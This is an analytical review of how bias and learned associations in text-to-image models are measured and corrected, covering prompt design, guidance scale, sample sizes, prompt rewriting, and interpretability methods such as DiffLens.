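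The clock problem is solved for some models but not others. Seedream 5 Pro and both versions of GPT 2.5 got every picture right when the prompt gave the time in digits, and did so again in 18 pictures each on a second platform. Grok Imagine 2.0 and Nano Banana 2.1 came close. Flux.3 got none right on either platform.

Binding explains only part of the remaining errors. When the prompt gave the time in digits, 309 of the 540 clocks were wrong or unreadable, and 136 of those (44%) showed 10:10. Most of the rest showed a different wrong time, and a few had the hour and minute hands swapped.

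Describing the hands in words without the drawing worked no better than digits, with 30% of the pictures fully correct. Adding the drawing raised this to 75%. MAI Image 2.5 can evidently draw the hands at the right angles, so it probably has trouble working out those angles from the words. In an earlier trial, six pictures had the requested time printed on the clock while the hands stayed at 10:10. But the drawing also made some clocks flatter and plainer, which Cazzaniga acknowledges may have made them easier to draw or read.

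The full wine glass is a similar case with much less evidence. OpenRouter's *All benchmarks* includes a prompt for a glass filled to the brim, on the grounds that almost every photograph of wine shows a glass about a third full. A blog post, *openais image 2 just killed the king*, describes a picture by GPT Image 2 with a full glass and a clock showing nearly the requested 3:50. So at least one recent model can do it, but one picture isn't enough to estimate how often it succeeds.

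### Splitting a contradictory prompt into stages

Huberman and colleagues tested a wider range of unusual requests. Their benchmark, ContraBench, has 40 prompts in which one concept has an association that conflicts with another part of the request, such as a professional boxer doing a split. ChatGPT generated candidate prompts, and people selected the final set. The researchers also built a second set, Whoops-Hard, from 100 especially difficult prompts in an existing collection of scenes that defy common sense.

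GPT-4o graded how well each picture matched its prompt from 1 to 5, and the researchers multiplied the average grades by 20 to give scores from 20 to 100. FLUX.1 dev, a 2024 model, scored 57 on ContraBench and 44 on Whoops-Hard. A score of 57 is an average grade of about 2.9 out of 5, which doesn't show how many pictures failed. Most could have been partly right, or about half could have failed completely. The same model scored 93 on simple, ordinary prompts, so it can usually follow instructions. But those prompts weren't matched to the contradictory ones, which may also have scored lower because they describe more complicated scenes.

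The researchers then changed the prompt during generation, because early denoising steps fix the layout and pose, and later steps can't undo them. For "a lion is doing a handstand", a language model supplied "a man is doing a handstand in the park" for steps 1 to 4 to set the pose, then a man in a lion costume for steps 5 and 6, and the lion for steps 7 to 50.

Splitting prompts this way raised FLUX's score to 66 on ContraBench and 62 on Whoops-Hard, and barely changed its score on ordinary prompts. The choice of stand-ins matters a lot. When the language model had no worked examples to follow, the Whoops-Hard score reached only 48.

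The improvement suggests that FLUX could already draw many of these scenes and that the associations of certain words interfered early in generation. Some of the improvement may come from the language model's better description of the scene. Giving FLUX the same description in a single prompt, instead of in stages, would help separate the two effects.

Huberman and colleagues blame 63% of the remaining failures on badly chosen stand-ins and 33% on limits of the generator, such as its difficulty drawing an empty swimming pool. That difficulty could itself be a binding association between pools and water. They also noticed that FLUX often drew strange scenes as cartoons, even when the prompt asked for photorealism. An auditor who checked only for the requested objects would miss this change of style.

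### When clothing changes the gender

Requesting one attribute sometimes brings along another that the prompt didn't mention. Li, Chang and Chen (2026) studied this in *How Bias Binds*, using prompts such as "an assistant wearing a pink hat". They tested 36 occupations on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model, with 200 pictures for each evaluation. Their measure of gender imbalance, the fairness discrepancy, is 0 for an even split and rises as the pictures become more one-sided.

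Adding a scarf raised the gender imbalance for assistants from below 0.6 to over 0.9, while adding a briefcase lowered it for secretaries. In the main comparison, which averaged over many additions, the imbalance rose from 0.26 to 0.35 for assistants but fell from 0.97 to 0.63 for nurses. The average across occupations was 0.69 with and without the additions. So clothing and objects can shift the gender default a good deal, but these figures don't show that they generally strengthen it.

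The additions could also weaken a correction. On the plain prompt, the debiasing method DGDebias reduced the imbalance for CEOs from 0.91 to 0.04. With clothing or an object added, it reduced the imbalance only from 0.92 to 0.61, which an auditor who tested only plain prompts would have missed.

Li, Chang and Chen also propose a score that an auditor can calculate for a prompt before generating any pictures from it:

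B(m, k) = Σ(i ≠ m) exp(s(i, k) / τ) / Σ(all i) exp(s(i, k) / τ)

s(i, k) = cos(c(m), c(i)) + cos(p(k), c(i))

Here c(m) is the embedding of the main word, such as "assistant", and c(i) is that of each selected word in the prompt. p(k) is the average embedding of pictures the researchers had generated from "a photo of a female" or "a photo of a male". cos measures how similar two embeddings are, and τ controls how much the largest similarities dominate. B is the share of the total that comes from the words other than the main one. It is computed for each gender, and the final score is its larger distance from 0.5. This is a flawed measure of gender bias because if every word were equally close to "male" and "female", B would be the same for both genders but could still be far from 0.5. A high score may therefore mean only that the added words outweigh the occupation.

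None of these prompts named a gender, so the study measures which gender the model defaults to for a whole phrase, not binding. A test of binding would use a prompt such as "a male assistant wearing a pink hat" and count how many of the images show a woman.

### Objects that go missing

Image generators can also fail on ordinary combinations. In *Decoding Correlation-Induced Misalignment in the Stable Diffusion Workflow for Text-to-Image Generation*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for "rusty tracks with an old train" and got tracks without a train. The model could draw each alone, and it drew both when asked for "an old train with rusty tracks".

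The researchers say this happens because trains almost always appear with tracks, while tracks often appear without a train. The text encoder reads left to right, so its representation of a word depends only on that word and earlier ones. In the failed prompt, "train" attended more to "tracks" (0.061) than to itself (0.055), whereas in the successful one, "tracks" attended less to "train" (0.044) than to itself (0.077). The representation of "train" in the failed prompt may therefore have been so close to that of "tracks" that the image network drew only the tracks.

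Tong and colleagues also tested whether this link was the cause, which attention figures can't establish, by retraining the text encoder to weaken it. The missing objects returned, though the guidance was changed at the same time, which strengthened the effect. People's ratings of how well the pictures matched the prompts rose from 1.86 to 3.60 out of 5. An automatic measure of the match, averaged over 30 prompts with 50 pictures each, rose only from 75.7 to 76.4. Neither figure measures how often an object was missing.

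Image generators also omit objects that have no particular correlation with each other. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) found that FLUX.1 dev drew both objects for 81% of two-object prompts but all six for only 18% of six-object prompts. If each object had the same independent chance of appearing, 81% for two would imply 90% for each and 53% for all six. The lower observed rate suggests that each object is more likely to be omitted when the prompt contains more of them. A test of binding has to account for these omissions, so the neutral combination should have as many objects as the unusual one.

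### Binding or poor composition?

Generators may fail on unusual prompts mainly because they understand language poorly or can't combine things, and learned associations may matter little. Some of the evidence fits this. Lei and colleagues tested ordinary and altered rules with simple symbols, which are easy to draw. Two models had trouble with both kinds of rules. FLUX.2 dev scored 0.53 on ordinary rules and 0.52 on altered ones, and Qwen-Image scored 0.40 on both.

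*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) collects 801 very hard prompts, including some that contradict common sense. Nano Banana Pro met every requirement in 28% of that subset, compared with 24% of all the prompts, so the subset wasn't unusually hard for it. GPT Image 2.5's overall success rate rose from 15% to 33% when a language model rewrote the prompts, so much of its difficulty was in working out what they required.

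Other results point to learned associations. *Lost in Translation* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "a tea cup of iced coke", where generators tend to draw the coke in a glass. Lei and colleagues took 113 rare pairs from that work and matched each with a common pair. Ten open models scored 0.92 to 0.99 on the common pairs and 0.80 to 0.90 on the rare ones. But a rare pair may be hard simply because the model has seen few examples of it.

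*Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (2023) looked at prompts in which one thing acts on another. When the requested direction was more common in the training data than the reverse, examples of the reverse made the pictures match the prompt less well. This effect was weaker when the reverse was more common, although the researchers had expected it to be stronger.

The two explanations can also both be true. *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) reports that DALL-E 3 drew "a dog chasing a cat" correctly in 21 of 30 attempts and did far worse with "a cat chasing a dog". A model that makes little use of word order will probably draw the more familiar scene. In that case, its poor language understanding causes the failure, and the association determines what the wrong picture looks like.

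Lei and colleagues tried to weaken the associations by replacing the names of objects and attributes with descriptions. All ten models improved, by 0.01 to 0.09. The descriptions may have helped by avoiding the associations of the usual words, or just by making the instructions clearer. Rewording the ordinary prompts in the same way would show how much clarity alone contributes.

The neutral combination is the most useful control. *Role Bias in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that models failed on "mouse chasing cat" but succeeded on "mouse chasing boy". The models can therefore draw a mouse chasing something, and mice rarely chase boys either, so rarity doesn't explain the failure. The likely cause is the familiar scene of a cat chasing a mouse. If a model fails just as often with the boy, the auditor has found poor composition but no evidence of binding.

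## How prompts, settings and reference data change the result

The same image generator can pass one output audit and fail another even if its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. The result also depends on the training pictures the auditor uses for comparison, the prompt's wording, the sampling settings and the number of pictures. In a commercial product, it also depends on software that edits the prompt before the model receives it.

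### Which captions to compare with

The clearest example comes from Seshadri and colleagues, who compared pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its training data for 62 occupations. They generated 500 pictures per occupation from each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They also took 500 random training pictures per occupation whose captions named it. By their measure, the model appeared to amplify the training data's gender imbalances by 12.57 percentage points on average.

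Much of this seems to have come from comparing prompts that never mentioned gender with training captions that sometimes did. In their figures for engineers, women appeared in 25% of the training pictures but only 10% of the generated ones. Women made up 40% of the training pictures whose captions mentioned gender, and 10% of those whose captions didn't. The model therefore matched the training pictures whose captions, like the prompts, didn't mention gender.

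Captions also tend to mention a mechanic's gender when it is unexpected. They gave it for 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. A word can also be used differently in captions and prompts. A "president" in a caption may run a company or a basketball team, but the model usually drew a head of state when prompted for a president.

Seshadri and colleagues therefore narrowed the comparison by dropping captions that mentioned gender and using a separate language model to select the 500 captions most similar to each prompt. In a further test, they used the training captions as prompts.

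| Training captions used for comparison | Prompts | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | Four short prompts | 12.57 |
| Those without gender words | Four short prompts | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | Four short prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar and without gender words | Four short prompts | 4.35 |
| Any that name the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |
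| Those without gender words | The captions themselves | 2.05 |

The 0.68 makes the model look better than it should, because many captions specified which gender to draw, and the generated images matched 98% of the time. The 2.05 is more informative. Both figures are small but statistically different from zero.

With the short prompts, about a third of the original effect remained after both corrections. The remainder varied a lot with the wording: it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". It was statistically significant for the portrait prompt and the prompt describing people at work, but not for the other two. The correction may also introduce error, since the language model that selected similar captions could have gender associations too.

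So most of the apparent amplification came from the choice of comparison. Comparing the outputs with all the training pictures of engineers is still reasonable for someone who cares about how the outputs portray engineers to users, but the whole gap isn't due to the model.

Some indirect support comes from *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024), in which Chen, Hirota and colleagues replaced between 20% and 100% of the pictures in a training set with ones that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had generated from the original captions. They then trained other models on the result. If Stable Diffusion consistently exaggerated bias when given real captions, the new models should have become more biased as the share of generated pictures rose. Instead, bias rose on some measures and fell on others. But the generated faces were often blurry, which may have kept the new models from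 learning demographic features at all.

The auditor also needs the version of the data that the model was trained on. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed graphic and explicit images before training. Models trained on the filtered data sometimes produced more images of men and fewer of women than models trained on the original data. An auditor who compared such a model with the unfiltered data could mistake the filter's effect for amplification.

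Seshadri and colleagues also found, as Balestri did, that small changes in wording can reverse a default. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) presents a program that searches for readable prompts with skewed outputs. In debiased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that looked balanced on hand-written prompts, the program found wordings that produced up to 76% men. Such a search shows how skewed the outputs can become, but not how often ordinary users would see skewed outputs.

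### Why strong guidance favours typical pictures

Guidance may explain some of the remaining amplification. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, point out that Seshadri and colleagues used only one guidance scale. At each step, the sampler combines its noise estimates for the user's prompt and for an empty one:

ε(w) = ε(empty) + w × (ε(prompt) − ε(empty))

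Here w is the guidance scale. At 0 the prompt has no effect, and at 1 the sampler uses the model's ordinary estimate for the prompt. Above 1 it moves past that estimate, further from the one made without the prompt. The default for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 7.5. Roos and colleagues number the scale differently, so that their 0 is 1 in this formula. Anyone copying a setting between papers has to check which numbering each one uses.

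In theory, guidance samples pictures from this distribution:

p(picture | prompt, w) ∝ p(picture) × p(prompt | picture)^w

The first factor is how likely the picture is without a prompt, and the second is how strongly the picture suggests the prompt. Raising the second factor to a higher power favours the pictures that suggest the prompt most strongly, which are usually the typical ones.

Suppose men make up half the people in a model's unprompted pictures and 90% of its surgeons when w is 1. A picture of a man is then nine times as likely to show a surgeon as a picture of a woman is. The odds that the model draws a surgeon as a man are 9 to 1 when w is 1, 81 to 1 when it is 2, and 729 to 1 when it is 3. Real shifts are smaller because some women look more like typical surgeons than some men do, and because samplers only approximate the formula.

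Kim and colleagues tested 33 occupations at five guidance scales. In FLUX.2, a recent open model, the gap between an occupation's highest and lowest share of women across the scales averaged 15.9 percentage points. They also prove that the shares in the theoretical distribution stay the same at every scale if pictures of men and of women suggest the prompt equally strongly.

The empty prompt also affects the result, because guidance exaggerates the differences between prompted and unprompted pictures. In FLUX.2, occupations with about 63% women at low guidance stayed near that share as guidance rose. Those with fewer women became more male, even when women started as a slight majority. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the unprompted pictures leaning female. When they shifted the empty prompt towards "male", the share that stayed steady moved to 50%, which supports their explanation.

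In one experiment by Roos and colleagues, strong guidance even removed a correlation. They gave each digit from 0 to 9 a usual colour, and the usual colour of 9 was grey. Grey was also the average of all the colours, so strong guidance pushed the pictures away from it, and the model stopped drawing grey 9s.

A model debiased at one guidance scale can produce a different gender balance at another. Kim and colleagues tested two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had been debiased at the default scale of 7.5. Between scales of 2.5 and 12.5, the share of women varied by 13.2 percentage points in one and 19.3 in the other. An audit run only at the default would miss this variation. Their method, StayFair, adjusts the empty prompt for each request and reduced the ranges to 7.6 and 9.4 points.

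### Steps and added noise

Roos and colleagues varied the sampling settings of models whose training data they knew. For digits in two colours, bias-aligned pictures made up a smaller share of the output than of the dataset at low guidance, and a larger share at high guidance.

They report a similar pattern for a dataset of portraits in which most young people are women and most old people are men. But they give the dataset's bias-aligned share as 95% in their description and as 99.5% alongside their main guidance results. If 97% of a model's outputs were bias-aligned, the model would have amplified the bias relative to the first figure but reduced it relative to the second. The digit results are better evidence because that dataset's bias-aligned share is clear.

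The number of denoising steps also affects the result. For the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures that showed men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased, so the share of women fell from about one in 20 to one in 77. A score for picture quality soon levelled off while the share of men continued to rise, so a user who chose the number of steps by quality alone would not notice this shift.

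Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. Roos and colleagues counted 5,990 pictures at six steps, the lowest setting, and 673 at 250 steps, the highest. With 673 pictures, a share of 98.7% has a margin of error of about one percentage point. Roos and colleagues can't say whether either share is higher than the share in the training data, because they didn't try to match captions to the prompt.

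They suggest that taking few steps causes numerical errors, which lead the sampler to rarer pictures. In the digit models, the number of steps mattered only if the sampler also added fresh noise along the way, and more noise strengthened the correlation. They suggest this happens because most paths through the denoising process lead to a common picture, so a random jump is more likely to land on one of those paths. No one has tested either explanation directly yet.

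### How many pictures an audit needs

Many of these shifts are smaller than the sampling error of a small audit. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use an interval that covers several guidance scales at once. It starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to the average of N independent scores between 0 and 1:

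P(|observed average − true average| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2Nε²)

An audit at K scales has K chances of an error this large, so the total probability is at most K times as high. Setting that total equal to α, the accepted risk of error, and solving for ε gives the half-width of the interval:

2K × exp(−2Nε²) = α

ε = √(ln(2K/α) / (2N))

With five scales (K = 5) and 95% confidence (α = 0.05), the margin is about ±0.16 for 100 pictures per scale and about ±0.05 for 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many pictures. The interval is conservative because it holds for any distribution of scores. When the shares are very uneven, the method Roos and colleagues use gives a narrower interval.

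Rahman and colleagues apply the interval to the largest gap between the model's average score and the reference at any scale. If the whole interval is within the tolerance, the audit supports the claim that the model is fair. If the whole interval is above the tolerance, the audit finds a violation. Otherwise, the audit is inconclusive.

Under this rule, a small audit may have too few pictures for any model to pass. With 100 pictures at each of five scales, the upper end of the interval is at least 0.16 even if the observed gap is zero, so with a tolerance of 0.10 the only possible results are "violated" and "inconclusive". No model could pass with fewer than 265 pictures per scale.

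Random variation also inflates the difference between the highest and lowest shares. If the true share of women is 50% at all five scales and the auditor generates 100 independent pictures at each, the highest and lowest observed shares will still differ by about 12 percentage points on average. Kim and colleagues used 100 pictures per occupation and scale in each run, so some of their 15.9 points probably comes from random variation. This effect would be smaller for occupations with very uneven shares, or if they reused the same starting noise at every scale.

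### A cheaper audit across guidance scales

Generating thousands of pictures at every guidance scale is slow, so Rahman and colleagues trained a small network, called a surrogate, to predict the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each of three prompts, they generated pictures at six guidance scales from 1,000 starting points. After each of the 50 denoising steps, they decoded the unfinished picture and used CLIP to score how masculine the person looked, from 0 to 1. The surrogate learned to predict how this score changes from step to step at a given scale, so it can simulate the final scores without generating any pictures.

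The surrogate was tested on 200 starting points that were not in its training data, at eight new guidance scales. Its error ranged from 0.010 to 0.093, measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount the predicted scores would have to move to match the real distribution. For comparison, the same distance was measured between repeated pairs of random samples from the real scores. In 18 of the 24 combinations of prompt and scale, the surrogate's error was no larger than the 95th percentile of those distances.

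All six failures involved the librarian and scientist prompts. The largest error was for the scientist prompt at a scale of 20, far above the training maximum of 9.

In the audit, Rahman and colleagues used 90% confidence and a tolerance of 0.10 around an even split. The table gives the intervals for the largest gap.

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | With StayFair |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.37 to 0.47, violated | 0.16 to 0.26, violated |
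| Librarian | 0.41 to 0.51, violated | 0.34 to 0.44, violated |
| Scientist | 0.07 to 0.17, inconclusive | 0.04 to 0.14, inconclusive |

These intervals cover sampling error but not the surrogate's own error, which could shift an average score by as much as the Wasserstein distance. The standard model's results for lawyers and librarians are far enough from the tolerance that this shift would not move them across it, but the StayFair result for lawyers is closer.

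The surrogate takes 0.26 seconds per sample and the full model takes 5.04, so the surrogate is 19.4 times faster once it is built. Training and testing it took 7,600 runs of the full model per prompt, whereas a direct audit with 1,000 pictures at each of eight scales would take 8,000. The surrogate therefore saves almost no time in an audit of that size. It becomes worthwhile if the auditor wants many more samples or scales for the same prompt, but each new prompt needs new training runs.

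### When software rewrites the prompt

Auditors of commercial products often can't choose the guidance scale or the number of steps, and may not know what prompt the image model received. In 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a change "at the system level" for prompts that described a person without giving race or gender. Users became 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI didn't explain how the change worked. According to Tech Policy Press's *Shining a Light on "Shadow Prompting"*, Thao Phan and Fabian Offert found evidence that the system was adding words such as "black" or "woman" to prompts.

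Language models now do much of this rewriting. Microsoft's *What is prompt transformation?* describes one that expanded prompts for DALL-E 3 to make the pictures "more diverse and higher-quality". In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5. When they asked DALL-E 3 for "a family", the rewritten prompt described an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children. Imagen's rewrite of "a couple" specified a man and a woman on a beach at sunset.

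Rewriting a prompt can also add stereotypes. The prompt "An opposition politician in Australia" became one for a politician in front of the Sydney Opera House with a koala in the foreground. Rewritten prompts for Finland often included words such as "snow" and "birch", even when the subject was advertising or politics.

Urman and colleagues tested whether the rewriting caused stereotypes in the pictures by giving the original and rewritten prompts to two open image models that don't rewrite prompts. They kept all other settings the same and used prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of the Australian pictures, and pubs and cobblestones of the British ones, only with the rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception, because the image models drew bindis and dhotis even when given the original prompts.

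This is good evidence that rewriting can create an association in a product's outputs. But the test covers only one rewriting model and four countries, and the open models may respond to the added words differently from GPT Image 1.5. An auditor who saw only the koala would have evidence of a fault in the product, but would be wrong to attribute it to the image model.

Some open models have a similar hidden step, in which a language model processes the prompt along with a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Park, An and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Stereotypical?* that removing these instructions weakened the gender associations in the text embeddings for neutral occupation prompts. Two people who run the same downloaded weights can therefore get different results if only one keeps the default instructions.

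Rewriting prompts can also make outputs more varied. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, used language models to rewrite prompts for Stable Diffusion and Flux, and found that this increased diversity and reduced bias without changing the generators. But added diversity can contradict what the user wanted. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, describe attempts to fix bias in image generators that either failed to produce diverse subjects or added diversity where it was inappropriate.

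The best way to separate the two sources is to repeat Urman and colleagues' test on the product's own image model, with and without the rewriting, but companies rarely allow this. Some return the rewritten prompt to developers through their API, but xAI stopped doing so around March 2026, before Urman and colleagues could include its system.

### What an audit report should state

The report needs to give the choices the auditor made in advance in enough detail for someone else to repeat the audit. It should include:

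- the exact version of the model, the date, and whether the pictures came from downloaded weights, a programming interface or a consumer app
- every prompt word for word, with the rewritten version and the system prompt where these are available
- the guidance scale and the formula it belongs to, the sampler, the number of steps, any added noise, the resolution and the random seeds
- the reference distribution and, if it comes from training data, the version of the dataset and the rule for selecting captions
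- the number of pictures generated, refused and discarded for each prompt
- the labelling method, including the exact question put to a labelling model, and its measured accuracy
- the tolerance, the confidence level, the number of comparisons and the interval for each result.

Refusals need to be counted separately because their rate can vary widely between sets of prompts. DALL-E 3 refused 72% of Urman and colleagues' Chinese-language political prompts about China, compared with less than 17% for each English-speaking country. The images it does produce may not be representative of what users ask for.

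If a company doesn't disclose a setting, the auditor should report it as unknown. The auditor should also keep the pictures and any rewritten prompts, because a commercial model may not stay available. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* notes that its existing DALL-E 3 deployments no longer work. Nobody can rerun an audit of those deployments, but other researchers could still check the labels and counts if the auditor saved the pictures.

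## Finding and changing features inside image generators

An auditor who has a model's weights can look for the cause of an association as well as count its effects. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called DiffLens. It finds the features inside the generator that influence a depicted person's gender, age or race, changes them during generation, and measures the effect on the pictures. Bohacek and colleagues took their features from a separate vision model instead.

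### How DiffLens works

Early versions of Stable Diffusion remove noise with a U-Net, a network that compresses the picture in stages and then expands it again. DiffLens records the activity at the network's narrowest point, the bottleneck, as a list of numbers, h, at each denoising step. A single number in h often responds to several unrelated things, so changing it directly would probably alter more than the attribute the auditor cares about.

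DiffLens therefore rewrites the activity with a k-sparse autoencoder. The first half of this small network, the encoder, turns h into a much longer list, s:

s = TopK(W_enc(h − b))

W_enc is a grid of learned weights and b is a learned offset. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activity from the few numbers that remain:

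ĥ = W_dec s + b

Training adjusts the weights to make the rebuilt activity as close as possible to the original:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

For Stable Diffusion, s has 5,120 entries, each of which is a feature. Shi and colleagues tried k values of 32, 64 and 128 and chose 32. With so few features active for each input, each feature tends to represent something that recurs across pictures, such as short hair. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as the part that detects and the decoder as the part that generates. Each feature's column in W_dec is the direction in which that feature pushes the activity.

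The next step is to find out which features influence an attribute. Shi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to estimate, from the bottleneck activity, the probability F that the picture shows, say, a man. They then divided this estimate among the features with a method called integrated gradients:

score(i) = (sᵢ − sᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(s′ + α(s − s′))/∂sᵢ dα

Here s′ is a baseline, such as every feature at zero, and α moves the features gradually from the baseline to their actual values. The derivative measures how much F responds to a small change in feature i. F flattens out near 0 and 1, so a feature that helped make the classifier certain might seem to have no influence at the end point. The method therefore averages the derivative over the path. The scores add up to the total change in F. If F rises from 0.50 to 0.95, for example, "short hair" might account for 0.30 and "moustache" for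 the other 0.15.

DiffLens adds up these scores over 1,000 generated pictures and all the denoising steps, then selects the 30 features with the highest totals. During generation, it multiplies the selected features by a number β, or adds β to them, and passes only the change back to the model:

h_new = h + W_dec(s_new − s)

To balance the outputs, the method picks a class at random for each batch of pictures and strengthens that class's features. The multipliers were 1.4 to 1.5 for gender, 3 for "old" and 5 for "Black".

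### Learned directions, an earlier method

Two years earlier, Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, had changed the same part of the network without an autoencoder. They learned a single direction, c, for each attribute. For "female", they generated 1,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 from prompts such as "a photo of a woman" and added noise to them. The model then had to estimate the noise, but with the prompt "a photo of a person" and with c added at the bottleneck. They kept the model fixed and adjusted only c to minimise the error:

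error = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, "a photo of a person", c)‖²

Here ε is the added noise, ε_θ is the model's estimate of it, and x_t is the noisy picture at step t. The prompt no longer indicates that the person is a woman, so c has to supply that information.

Adding the male or female direction at random made pictures of 36 professions much more balanced. On a scale where 0 means equal shares and 1 means only one group, the average imbalance fell from 0.68 to 0.17 for gender and from 0.56 to 0.23 for race. For gender, that is a change from about an 84/16 split to about 58/42. The effect varied by profession, with the imbalance falling from 0.92 to 0.06 for CEOs but only from 0.64 to 0.36 for secretaries.

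### What DiffLens changed

Shi and colleagues compared DiffLens with latent directions and three other methods on Stable Diffusion. Latent Editing also learns a vector for each class, H-Distribution uses a classifier to guide the bottleneck activity towards a target distribution, and fine-tuning retrains the model. They generated 500 pictures each of doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists, and measured the fairness discrepancy:

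FD = √(Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²)

Here pᵢ is a class's average probability according to a separate face classifier, and qᵢ is its target, in this case an equal share. The worst possible score is 0.71 for two genders, 0.82 for three age groups and 0.87 for four racial groups. (*How Bias Binds* must have scaled its scores differently, since some were higher than 0.71 for gender.)

| Method | Gender | Age | Race |
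|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |
| Latent directions | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 |
| H-Distribution | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 |
| Latent Editing | 0.408 | 0.682 | 0.524 |

DiffLens changed the typical gender split from about 90/10 to about 53/47. It did nearly as well on age, but two older methods clearly beat it on race. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it had trouble identifying some racial features precisely, and suggest that unbalanced training data may be partly responsible.

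In a face generator that takes no prompt, DiffLens reduced the discrepancy from 0.226 to 0.002 for gender, from 0.592 to 0.401 for age and from 0.718 to 0.447 for race. Latent Editing reduced the race discrepancy further, to 0.317, although it had done worse than DiffLens on race in Stable Diffusion.

Image quality held up well by the usual measure, FID, which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs (lower is better). For Stable Diffusion, it fell from 120.1 to 112.8 after the gender change, to 99.2 after the age change and to 119.9 after the race change. The lower scores don't necessarily mean that the individual pictures looked better. The reference set was a large collection of real portraits, so more varied ages alone would bring the generated set closer to it.

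For auditors, the most useful result comes from Shi and colleagues' tests of the separate parts of their method on the face generator. Changing the most active autoencoder features, without checking their influence on gender, raised the imbalance from 0.226 to 0.303. Changing original units chosen by influence, without the autoencoder, cut the imbalance to 0.072 but raised FID from 33.4 to 41.7. Using both the autoencoder and the influence scores gave an imbalance of 0.002 and an FID of 31.9. Strong activity is therefore a poor guide to which features matter, and the autoencoder mainly helps to avoid damaging the rest of the picture.

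### An autoencoder in the text encoder

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, looked for gender associations before they reach the image network. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the text encoder's activity for 257,478 short biographies, each labelled with a gender and one of 28 professions. For each profession P, they calculated a gender direction:

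d(P) = average features for men in P − average features for women in P

During generation, they decoded this direction and subtracted a small amount of it from the representation of the job word. They generated ten pictures for each of 83 professions and measured the average share of the more common gender. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average share fell only from 85.2% to 83.5%.

That is a difference of 14 pictures out of 830, which could be chance. The scale also exaggerates the imbalance. Even a perfectly balanced generator would average about 62%, because ten random pictures seldom split five and five. On the larger SDXL, the share fell by over 6%, but the Inception Score, which measures quality and variety, dropped from 13.8 to 10.3. The three older models' scores barely changed.

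The small effect may mean that much of the association arises in the image network. It may also mean that Wu and colleagues subtracted too little, or that biographies give a poor estimate of what the job words carry in a prompt. Repeating the test at several strengths would help distinguish these explanations.

### When a feature shows an internal tie

To show that an image generator internally links "surgeon" with "man", an auditor has to establish that the depicted person's gender can be read from the model's activity, that changing the relevant feature changes the gender, and that the word "surgeon" activates that feature. Studies often establish only the first two and then describe the feature as the source of the bias.

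Suppose a "man" feature is highly active whenever the picture shows a man, and strengthening it turns women into men. Both would be true of any model that can draw men, including one that draws half its surgeons as women. The auditor therefore also has to test whether the word "surgeon" affects the feature, by comparing its activity for the prompt "a surgeon" with its activity for "a person". Even a difference could be misleading, because the feature may only respond to a man who has already taken shape in the picture for some other reason.

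A better test is to generate surgeons while holding the feature at the level it has for "a person":

effect through the feature = p(man | surgeon) − p(man | surgeon, feature held at its "person" level)

If the share of men falls from 97% to 60%, this feature accounts for 37 percentage points of the association. If the share stays at 97%, the model produces the association through something other than this feature, even though the feature can control gender.

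DiffLens doesn't include this test. Its classifier could detect gender from the bottleneck, and changing the selected features changed the gender of the people pictured. But the face generator takes no prompt, so there is no concept for gender to be tied to. In Stable Diffusion, strengthening male or female features at random would help balance almost any skewed set of pictures, whatever had caused the skew. Shi and colleagues call these "bias features", but have only shown that they are gender features. The same objection applies to latent directions, which Li and colleagues learned from pictures of people in general.

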